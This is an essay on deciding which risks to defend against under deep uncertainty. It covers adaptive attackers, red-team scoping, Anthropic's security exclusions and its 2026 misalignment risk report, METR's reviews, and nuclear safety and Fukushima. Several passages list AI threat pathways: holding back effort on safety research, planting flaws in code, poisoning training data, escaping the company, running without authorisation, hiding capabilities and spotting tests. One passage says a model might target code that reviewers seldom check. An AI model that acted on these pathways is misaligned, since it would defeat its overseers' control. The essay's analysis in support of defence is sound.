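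A cutoff doesn't help when nobody knows which side of it the probability is on. In the main example, a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 falls inside the range, so the developer would ignore the threat if the low end were correct and defend against it if the high end were. The best guess of 1 in 10,000 is above the cutoff, but the developer could not justify using that single number.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to justify a definite probability for very improbable outcomes, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round their probabilities down to zero. The argument applies to outcomes that people already have reason to consider very improbable, such as the mugger's magic. If a threat could be as likely as one in a hundred, the developer doesn't yet have reason to consider it very improbable.

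### Looking for a result that is good enough

Engineers and policy analysts who work under deep uncertainty often prefer *robust satisficing*. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances.

Analysts at RAND developed Robust Decision Making around the turn of the millennium to find such options. They simulate a very large number of possible futures and look for the conditions in which each plan fails. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a study from 2000 that compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. The study measured each policy's regret across 1,611 sets of assumptions representing the plausible futures. It then identified which policy would be better at different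 probabilities of severe climate damage, without having to establish which probability was correct.

In the 5-unit example, suppose the developer accepts an expected loss of up to 30 units. Defending meets this standard across the whole range, since its expected loss never exceeds 25. Not defending meets it only if the probability is 0.003 or lower, so the developer should defend. If the limit were 4 units, defending would never meet it, because the defence alone costs 5. Not defending would meet it at any probability up to 0.0004, so the developer should not defend. A developer can therefore get the answer it wants by choosing the standard, unless it has to set and justify the standard beforehand.

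Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper difficulty: a measure of robustness may itself amount to a probability. With the limit of 30 units, not defending is acceptable in about 30 percent of the range on an ordinary scale, but in about 87 percent on a scale that counts factors of ten. Whether it is acceptable in most of the range therefore depends on the scale. To choose a scale, the developer has to give some probabilities more weight than others, and deep uncertainty was supposed to rule that out.

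They think this objection may have an answer. In the example, the developer doesn't need a scale to compare the two options, because defending is acceptable in every case where not defending is, and in some others. The difficulty returns when each of two defences works in futures where the other fails.

The reason to settle for "good enough" is also unclear, since a developer could care about robustness and still look for the best result. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a defence based on approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. They treat each possible future, or each probability in the range, as a voter and the options as candidates.

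Suppose the voters are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to one in a hundred. If each voted only for its best option, about 70 percent would vote against defending, because they are below the break-even probability. But if each approved every option with an expected loss of no more than 30 units, all would approve of defending and only 87 percent would approve of not defending. This result is more sensible, since defending raises the expected loss of each voter in the first group by less than 5 units and lowers that of some others by as much as 75. However, counting the voters still requires choosing a scale, so the comparison with voting is better as an argument for satisficing than as a solution to the problem of hidden probabilities.

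Robust satisficing can't rank 200 identical-looking threats either, but it can change what the developer buys. Suppose the developer could spend the same 100 units on monitoring all its models, which would cut the risk from every threat by 10 percent. If 20 unknown threats each have a probability of one in a hundred and the rest are negligible, monitoring prevents an expected loss of about 200 units, whichever threats those are. Twenty specific defences chosen at random prevent 160 on average, and have about a 1 in 9 chance of missing all the likely threats. Monitoring is therefore the safer purchase unless the developer can identify the likely threats, in which case specific defences would be far better.

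Such a broad measure might also help against threats that nobody has listed. Mogensen and Thorstad mention a similar argument, that options which do well across all the futures people have imagined are more likely to avoid catastrophe in unforeseen ones. They are not sure whether to endorse it. The argument is more convincing for monitoring, which could detect unfamiliar behaviour, than for a filter that blocks only a fixed list of questions.

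## Attackers who adapt, and what red teams should be asked to test

A ranking of threats by expected loss can become inaccurate once a defender acts on it, because an attacker may respond by switching targets or methods. Strengthening buildings in one city does not make an earthquake more likely to strike the next, but a terrorist or criminal may look for whichever city is less protected.

### Two routes

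Suppose an attacker can use either of two routes. A successful attack would cause 60 units of loss through the first route and 40 through the second. The defender has a fixed amount of effort to divide between them, and putting a given percentage of that effort into one route reduces the loss there by the same percentage.

In the past, 90 percent of attacks used the first route. If that pattern continues, the defender should put all the effort into defending that route. One attack in ten will then come by the second route and cause a loss of 40, for an expected loss of 4 per attack. But an attacker who notices will switch to the second route and cause a loss of 40 every time. The 90 percent figure accurately described how attackers behaved under the old defence.

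The defender could instead put 60 percent of the effort into the first route and 40 percent into the second. An attack by either route then causes a loss of 24 (60 × 0.4 for the first, 40 × 0.6 for the second), so the attacker gains nothing by switching. Any other split would leave one route with a loss above 24.

| Defence | Loss if attackers keep their old habits | Loss if the attacker switches |
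|---|---|---|
| All effort on the first route | 4 | 40 |
| Effort split 60/40 | 24 | 24 |

The split reduces the expected loss from attackers who switch routes, but it raises the expected loss from 4 to 24 if the attacker never switches. Concentrating on the first route gives an expected loss of 4 + 36q, where q is the probability that the attacker will switch. This exceeds 24 only when q is above about 56 percent, so a defender who believes that most attackers repeat what worked before should concentrate on the first route.

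An attacker who can't see how the defender has divided the effort can still ensure an average loss of 24, whatever the division, by using the first route 40 percent of the time. This 40 percent comes from the sizes of the losses and each side's options, and it is very different from the 90 percent in the historical record.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how to divide a limited budget among many sites. It finds that the defender should concentrate on the sites where spending has the greatest effect if the danger comes from chance, but should spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites if the danger comes from a strategic opponent.

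The US government faced this problem after September 11, 2001. In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Dozens of experts estimated how likely terrorists were to choose a particular target, choose a particular agent and obtain it. Computer models then estimated the consequences.

At DHS's request, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the work. Its report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticised mathematical mistakes, models more detailed than the data could support, and the treatment of terrorists' behaviour. The last objection is clearest in a draft that DHS (2008) quoted in a rebuttal, which said that how likely terrorists are to pick a particular attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts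 should start from what terrorists want and can do, and work out what they would choose, as in the calculation above that gave 40 percent.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) argued that the DHS method would have dismissed the September 11 attacks. Experts would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center as a target and planes as the weapon, and multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a very small risk. This criticism is only partly fair to DHS, because any attack described in detail is improbable, and adding up all the possible attacks may still give a large total. The stronger point is that terrorists choose a target and a weapon that go well together, so an analyst who treats those choices like independent equipment failures will underestimate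 the probability of the combination.

The committee suggested three kinds of model to replace the fixed probabilities. In one, the defender invests in protection that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses the best response, and the defender then uses the available resources to limit the damage.

DHS replied that its experts had already considered terrorists' objectives when estimating probabilities. It objected that the proposed models assumed terrorists would know which choices cause the most harm, when even the US government could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. An analyst would need to know what terrorists *believe* an attack would achieve, and DHS said no such data existed. This is a good reason not to assume that every attacker plans perfectly. DHS also reported that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of its rankings, but agreement between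 two of its own methods doesn't show that either predicts what terrorists will do.

In a 2010 journal article, Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended the use of probabilities. They considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They also argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the subject is a terrorist or a nuclear reactor.

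Gerald Brown, who had served on the National Academies committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox answered them in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Brown and Cox point out that publishing an estimate can make it wrong. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood, an attacker might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The attack in the middle then becomes the most likely. Publishing an estimate can also make it come true, if the attacker tries whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed.

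Keeping the estimates secret would not solve the problem, because attackers do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, everyone knows that plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for only one of the plans, or to 200,000 for either plan.

If the attacker learns nothing more, they will choose B. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 480,000. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. They will use B when it will, which is 60 percent of the time, and otherwise try A. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but defending against both now saves 576,000. The probability that the attacker will choose A has risen from zero to 40 percent,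 although the defender has learned nothing new.

Past success rates can also point to the wrong defence, as these invented figures from Brown and Cox show.

| Attackers | Successes with plan A | Successes with plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Plan B works better for both groups of attackers, and Plan A looks four times as dangerous in the totals only because elite attackers nearly always used it. A defender who strengthened the protection against A might push attackers towards B and roughly double their success rate. An AI developer's records of misuse could be misleading in the same way if some methods succeed most often only because skilled people prefer them.

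Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods based on such simple examples would work for real terrorism. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) responds that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The paper also warns against trusting a high accuracy score. Developers of a military system for predicting conflicts found that they could come close to its 80 percent accuracy target by relying largely on whether a country had recently had a conflict, but a model that does this misses every new outbreak.

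Brown and Cox show that a fixed probability of attack can lead to a bad defence, but their examples still rely on probabilities that each plan will succeed. They also accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. A practical compromise is to ask experts how likely each attack would be *under each defence being considered*. Righetti's bioterrorism model does a simple version of this by raising the rate of attempts when AI makes an attack easier. Experts would still lack the attacker's private knowledge, so a defender should also check how each defence performs if the experts are wrong about the attacker's choice.

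### What to tell a red team

People who misuse an AI model can often adapt more easily than a terrorist choosing between cities. If the model refuses a request, they usually lose little and can try something else. One expert may also find a way around a safeguard and share it with thousands of novices. A red team that tests only the methods seen in past misuse may therefore help defend against methods that attackers are about to abandon.

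Average results can hide a weakness. Suppose a red team tries twenty methods equally often, and nineteen always fail while one always works. The average success rate is 5 percent, but an attacker who finds the working method will succeed every time. The developer needs to know how much skill, time and money it takes to find that method.

Security engineers therefore usually define an attacker by resources and access. For example, the security levels from the research organisation RAND describe the most capable attackers that a developer should be able to stop from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This works well against attackers who adapt, because they can change methods quickly but can't as easily acquire a large budget or a job inside the company.

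Anthropic used this approach in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Its standard for preventing misuse required red-teaming to show that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. As an example of a well-resourced team seeking new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's 2026 policy describes a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities.

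A red team's instructions could therefore specify the attacker's budget, skills, time and access, and let the testers choose the method. After the developer fixes a weakness, the testers should attack again, because the fix may only have moved the problem. DHS's objection to perfect planners applies here, because testers who know exactly how a filter works may find weaknesses that a novice never would. The developer should therefore report separately what testers achieved with and without that knowledge. Skilled testers are still useful when the threat model concerns novices, because novices can use methods that experts have shared.

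Since a red team can't imitate attackers much more skilled than itself, developers also need outside testers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes paying outsiders to report ways around the company's safeguards and watching public forums and black markets for other workarounds. Anthropic now aims for its internal red team to find more weaknesses than the participants in its reward programme combined. This lets the company check its testers against people who choose their own methods.

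Publishing the scope may help attackers. In 2025, Anthropic withheld details of the threats it had prioritised because releasing them could make attempted misuse more likely. This is a reasonable response to Brown and Cox's point about published estimates, but outsiders then find it harder to tell whether the company has left out an important threat. Independent reviewers with confidential access could check the scope without publishing it.

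The sabotage scenario needs two kinds of test, because Anthropic includes in it both models that pursue dangerous goals and models that make innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. Innocent mistakes resemble equipment failures, so reviewers can concentrate on the parts of the code where mistakes are most common or most harmful. A model trying to weaken a monitoring tool might look for parts that reviewers seldom check. Testers should therefore assume that such a model can identify those parts, and the developer should spread some reviews across code with no history of problems.

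### The attackers ASL-3 left out

No developer can defend against an attacker with unlimited resources, so someone has to decide how strong an attacker to defend against. Nuclear regulators have the same problem when they specify which attackers a power plant must withstand.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The security part of ASL-3 was meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. According to Anthropic's policy at the time, these attackers included criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. "Sophisticated" referred to access more than skill,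 and covered anyone who had continuing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

Anthropic had broadened the exclusion of insiders that month. According to its list of changes, the policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Anthropic said it excluded the states and the ten groups because the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm", and that it expected further testing to confirm this. It excluded insiders in a footnote, without giving a reason there.

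In this explanation, Anthropic argued that such thefts would add little harm, without calling them implausible or estimating their probability. If that is true, the expected loss stays small even if theft is likely. The argument is reasonable for a state that already employs weapons scientists and keeps the stolen model to itself. It is weaker if the state passes the model to a terrorist group or loses control of it. It also doesn't justify excluding insiders, who could sell the weights to someone much less capable than a state.

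By 2026, Anthropic attributed the same exclusions to the investment that stronger security would require. Cost is probably also why it excluded insiders in 2025, though Anthropic did not say so at the time.

A developer that records why it excluded each attacker can tell when to reconsider. If it excluded a state because the state would gain little from a model, it should reconsider once its models can help experts as well as novices. If protection cost too much, it should reconsider when security becomes cheaper or the possible harm grows. If theft was unlikely, it should reconsider when it finds evidence of new attempts.

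Anthropic already recommends that developers defend against a wider range of attackers if their AI systems can automate the research of large, top-tier teams. It says they should protect these systems against users backed by leading states, and against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. For security against theft, it wants them to consider the strongest *plausible* attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. A well-resourced competitor could therefore leave this group by accepting such a regime, even if it remained just as capable.

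### Where probability still helps

A developer that defines attackers by their resources still needs at least a rough idea of how many there are of each kind to decide how much to spend on stopping them. Anthropic lists the number of potential attackers among the uncertainties it continues to assess, along with how long someone would need access to a model to get significant help from it.

Suppose 1,000 people would try to misuse a model if the easiest successful method took a day, 100 if it took a month, and 5 if it took a year. Safeguards that raise the time from a day to a month deter 900 people. Raising it to a year deters another 95. If both improvements cost the same and all the attackers would do similar harm, the first is much better value. The second could still be worth making if the 100 people left after the first are those most able to cause a catastrophe.

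These estimates hold up better when attackers adapt than a forecast of which method attackers will choose, because the estimates concern the easiest method left after safeguards are added. The red team can measure how long that method takes, and investigators can estimate how many people have the time and money to use it. Both figures need regular updates, since a shared shortcut or a more capable AI assistant could cut the time needed from a year to a day.

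## What a safety case can say about threats no one can quantify

A developer brings its red-team results and other evidence together in a safety case. The main claim might be "releasing this model will not let a novice make a pathogen". Narrower claims support it, for example that the filter blocks dangerous questions, that novices cannot get around it, and that nobody can steal an unfiltered copy. Each narrower claim rests on evidence, such as a month of failed attempts by testers. A good case also records doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, the testers may have been less skilled than real attackers. The developer has to answer that doubt or leave it in the case as a limit on the conclusion.

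A safety case can cover a threat that no one can quantify, because if a model cannot do something that every novice would need from it, the path is blocked however many novices try. But it can still miss a threat. For example, if a business customer is allowed to switch the filter off for its own users, all three narrower claims could be true and the top claim still false. The top claim therefore also depends on the coverage claim, that the narrower claims cover every route that matters, and the developer should be no more confident in the top claim than in the coverage claim.

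### How Anthropic adds up the risk

Anthropic made its coverage claim explicit in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The misalignment section deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour by these models, after safeguards, and divides it into three parts:

total risk = risk through eight listed pathways + risk through unlisted pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

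Misalignment is engineered if a person or another AI system put it there on purpose, for example by tampering with training data. Otherwise it emerged by itself. The eight pathways are:

- holding back effort across safety research in general;
- undermining particular pieces of safety research;
- planting flaws in code to help later misaligned models;
- poisoning the training data of later models;
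- escaping from the company and operating independently;
- running without authorisation inside the company;
- undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers;
- undermining decisions in major governments.

Anthropic then splits the risk through the listed pathways according to the kind of misalignment that might cause it. *Known* misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models have. *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations. *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each kind is a product:

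risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This is the expected-loss sum with one more factor. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz calls these formulas accounting identities, meaning that they are true by definition. He doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in them, and Anthropic describes those quantities in words rather than numbers.

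| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with harm, as low | Rated together with probability | Low |

Anthropic argues that the kinds of misalignment it knows exist cause little harm, but for kinds that could cause a lot of harm, it relies more on their being unlikely. This is a sensible way to reason about threats that have no record, and readers can see which claim to challenge in each case.

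The ratings are hard to combine without agreed definitions. If "low" means 1 in 10, multiplying two lows gives 1 in 100, but if it means 1 in 100, the result is 1 in 10,000. Mowshowitz finds no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" in the report and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". He would be inclined to rate the risk as medium.

Combining risk ratings causes a problem too. Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" in February to "low", but held that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". As Mowshowitz points out, the overall rating must be at least "low", because Anthropic gives that rating to engineered misalignment, which is only one part of the total. Even rough numerical ranges would have made the inconsistency hard to miss.

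The claims also depend on each other. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Several later claims rely on the inference that there is little misbehaviour because none has been observed, which is fair only if Claim 1 is true. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. An error in Claim 1 could therefore make several terms in the sum too small at once.

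### Whether eight pathways are enough

Anthropic's coverage claim is Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". It takes up about two pages of a 186-page document, compared with about nine for Claim 1. Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of. For each pathway, it argues either that the harm is unlikely or that it would notice and contain the problem in time.

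One criticism is that the only evidence this gives about unlisted pathways is that no one has thought of a worse one. A failed search is some evidence that none exists, but how much depends on who searched and how hard. Anthropic made a fairly serious effort. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says the company's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The report identified nine "representative" pathways.

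If the listed pathways are representative, the list doesn't have to be complete, because defences that stop them should also stop unlisted ones. Mowshowitz considers the list useful and even necessary, but he rejects this inference. He argues that Anthropic designed its defences with these eight pathways in mind, so its success against them is a poor guide to how it would do against a ninth. He thinks the list would be better evidence if it were a "held out test set", which in machine learning means examples that developers keep back during training to test whether a model has learned something general.

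A developer could test its safety case by settling on its safeguards, asking outsiders to write twenty new pathways to harm, and counting how many the safeguards would stop. It could also have two teams list pathways separately. If each team names ten and nine match, the lists probably miss few obvious ones, but if only two match, there are probably many more to find. Teams that have read the same papers will agree too often, though, and neither exercise can reveal a danger no one can imagine.

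A claim that a model lacks some ability can cover threats no one has listed, because the model can't follow any pathway to harm that requires that ability. Anthropic (2025) built its pilot report on three general claims about Claude Opus 4, then analysed the pathways separately because the claims were not sufficient by themselves. The evidence gave strong reassurance about any pathway, listed or not, that needed long, highly reliable work and evasion of detection. It gave less reassurance about pathways without those requirements, so Anthropic had to examine them one at a time.

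Arguments that a model is incapable of harm get weaker as models improve. By late 2025, Bowman was reporting that models could "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. When a developer can no longer make this argument, more of its safety case depends on the list of threats it defends against.

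A definition can also narrow what a safety case covers. In February, Anthropic counted it as sabotage if a model inadvertently altered the results of safety research. The August threat model leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code, as Mowshowitz notes, so it would no longer cover a careless model that corrupted a safety experiment, although the damage would be the same. Mowshowitz thinks this omission matters because the failures at OpenAI that led up to the Hugging Face hack mostly did incidental harm, including to the company's training process.

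Anthropic describes four limitations of its misalignment case: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as models grow, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These are serious doubts about the eight pathways, but the list has no separate entry for the possibility that the case missed a pathway.

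Such gaps matter most when a developer uses the case to justify a wider conclusion. In February, Anthropic stated that risks were low for each of its "priority threat models", a properly limited claim. It then concluded, "with this in mind", that its development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test has to include all the important costs, so the conclusion needs a claim that the priority threats, and the pathways considered within each, leave out nothing important.

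### A conclusion its evidence did not support

The February report also showed that reviewers can accept a safety case's conclusion without accepting its argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate.

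By then most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 49 percent, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

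Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations, and it warned that people may feel pushed towards reassuring answers when their employer follows up. Anthropic also told employees at the start that it would use the survey for "ruling out or in" a higher level of danger, and it put the crucial question in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity had already made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

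Two gaps in coverage would have remained even with better survey questions. First, Anthropic ruled out only *full* automation of research. A model that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results could greatly speed up progress while people still chose the direction, and this might bring on the same dangers. Second, Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for every other field. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument that automation would not become dangerous sooner in, say, biology or cybersecurity. Without that argument, evidence about AI research could not support a conclusion about "any domain".

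METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the February report. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Based on the February report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, and published an updated review that drops its complaint about the miscount and one minor complaint but keeps the rest. METR also recommended a larger survey, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". By August, Anthropic had evidence beyond a survey, including a new test that, as Mowshowitz describes it, measures how many of the company's past technical problems a model can correctly diagnose. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, and Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its research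 staff would score about 85 percent. The company also considered whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, so its argument no longer depended only on ruling out full automation.

METR also reviewed this section, with much greater access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk had been low but disagreed with a supporting claim. It thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the doubling of pace.

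The misalignment section received a lighter check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether its conclusion follows from the evidence and suggest missing pathways, but they can't look for evidence that the company left out. According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the methodology that month and affirmed that the risk was low.

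### The chance that the argument is wrong

The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg worked out how much a possible mistake in the argument should affect a stated risk. Their paper *Probing the Improbable* (2010) used the example of physicists' assurances that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth. An argument that gives a tiny probability of disaster is only as good as its theory, its model and its calculations, and any of these may contain an error. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

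P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the risk stated in the safety case, and P(X | not A) is the risk if the argument is flawed. An argument is flawed if it fails to support its figure, even if the figure happens to be right.

Suppose a developer puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1 percent chance that its argument is flawed, and if so, the risk is one in a thousand:

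P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. More work on the original estimate would barely change the total, which would still be about 10 in a million even if the developer lowered the stated risk to one in a billion.

With the same 1 percent chance of a flaw, the total risk would be below one in a million only if the risk given a flaw were below 1 in 10,000, even if the stated risk were zero. The developer would need a separate reason to believe that, because its main argument can't be used to estimate the risk if that argument is wrong. METR's review of the February report supplied such a reason. METR had decided that Anthropic's evidence did not support the conclusion, so it had to assess the risk without that argument. It judged this risk to be very low based on its own tests and the model's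 public record.

The formula does not produce a credible probability where none existed, because the risk given a flaw is often as hard to estimate as the original risk. If the risk given a flaw could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a hundred, the total in the example could be anywhere from 1 to about 101 in a million. A flawed estimate may also be too high, since the developer may have made cautious assumptions. But when the stated risk is extremely small, the true figure can be only slightly lower, while it could be far higher.

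An argument can be flawed because its list of threats is incomplete. The calculation is simpler in this case, because the risk from missing threats is just added to the total. Suppose the listed threats carry a combined risk of 1 in a million, and there is a 10 percent chance that the list omits an important pathway with a risk of 1 in 10,000. The possible omission adds 10 in a million, so the total is again about 11 in a million, even though every number in the safety case is right.

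A developer that has quantified only its listed threats should therefore present the result as the risk from those threats, and state separately what it assumes about the rest. For sabotage by a misaligned model, nobody can credibly supply figures like the example's 10 percent and 1 in 10,000, so the developer will have to state that assumption as a wide range or in words. The calculation can still guide spending. In the example, making the listed threats ten times less likely lowers the total risk by 0.9 in a million, while halving the chance of a missing pathway, by searching for such pathways and dealing with any that are found, would lower it by about 5 in a million.

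## What safety engineers, insurers and emergency planners have required

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants have long had to choose which disasters a company must prepare for, often before any of them had happened. Most now use probabilities for some decisions and deliberately ignore them for others.

### Reactors and the list of accidents

In the 1950s and 1960s, nuclear regulators had few reactors and hardly any serious accidents from which to estimate frequencies. They required each plant to withstand a list of accidents, known as the design basis, that engineers considered credible. The best-known is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The operator has to show that the emergency systems would still cool the fuel if the pipe broke and one component of those systems also failed, but doesn't have to calculate how often such pipes break.

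A fixed list draws attention away from whatever is not on it. In 1975, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, traced many accident sequences and estimated the probability of each from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. The study found that small leaks combined with other failures and human error contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large pipe breaks did.

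Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The study had ranked this kind of accident high, so its ranking was useful even though its totals were unreliable. Since 1995, NRC policy has been to supplement the design basis with probabilistic assessment.

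The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every nuclear power plant to be able to defeat a hypothetical group of attackers, which it calls the "design basis threat". The attackers are well trained, carry automatic weapons and may use a vehicle bomb, a cyberattack or help from an insider. The NRC gives no probability for such an attack. It revises the description as attackers' methods change, and added truck bombs in 1994, a year after terrorists used one at the World Trade Center. Plants test their guards against mock attackers.

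The NRC leaves out attacks by enemy states and deliberate airliner crashes because it limits the threat to what a private guard force can reasonably stop. Anthropic similarly excludes state attackers, but the NRC can count on the armed forces to deal with the attackers it leaves out.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup power supply. Three reactor cores melted. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, found that the designers had based the flood defences on a tsunami from Chile that reached 3.1 metres at a nearby port in 1960. The designers had no records of large tsunamis starting off the plant's own coast, and took that lack of records as support for the low figure. The operator, TEPCO, later made several higher estimates.

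| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | A new Japanese method that relied on past tsunamis | 5.7 m |
| 2009 | The same method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2007–2009 | A trial calculation for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima | About 15 m |
| March 11, 2011 | The actual tsunami | 14–15 m |

The seawalls could stop a wave of 5.5 metres. News outlets such as TheJournal.ie gave the design height as 5.7 metres, which was a later estimate. TEPCO raised some pump motors after the 2009 estimate, but it did not act on the trial calculation because it and the regulator thought the method needed more study. An engineering society was still reviewing the method when the tsunami came. TEPCO had taken no interim precautions against a 15-metre wave, and the regulator had not demanded any.

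Either standard could have failed at Fukushima. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off the coast there credible, so a panel judging plausibility might have dismissed it, even though earthquakes that large had struck similar geological settings in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964. Whether a panel decides that a threat "fits existing knowledge" therefore depends on how widely it looks for that knowledge.

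A probability standard would have needed better estimates than TEPCO had. The Japan Times (2015) quoted the IAEA's finding that the plant had weaknesses "not fully evaluated by a probabilistic safety assessment". TEPCO's assessments left out flooding inside the plant and made optimistic assumptions about its staff. But an analyst who relied on the same local records as the designers would still have judged a 15-metre wave extremely unlikely.

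By 2009, TEPCO knew how a tsunami could cause an accident and had calculated how high one might be, but experts had not agreed on the probability. While they debated it, TEPCO could have put the generators in watertight rooms or on higher ground. One air-cooled generator kept working and powered Units 5 and 6, which avoided a meltdown. The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was, because people remember the trial calculation that came true and forget those that did not. The case supports inexpensive interim protection more strongly than it supports rebuilding a plant after every alarming calculation.

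The reactors also shook harder than their designers had expected, without notable damage to safety equipment. Japanese engineers had built in large margins against earthquakes, but not against floods. A large margin can protect a plant even when the estimate behind its design is wrong.

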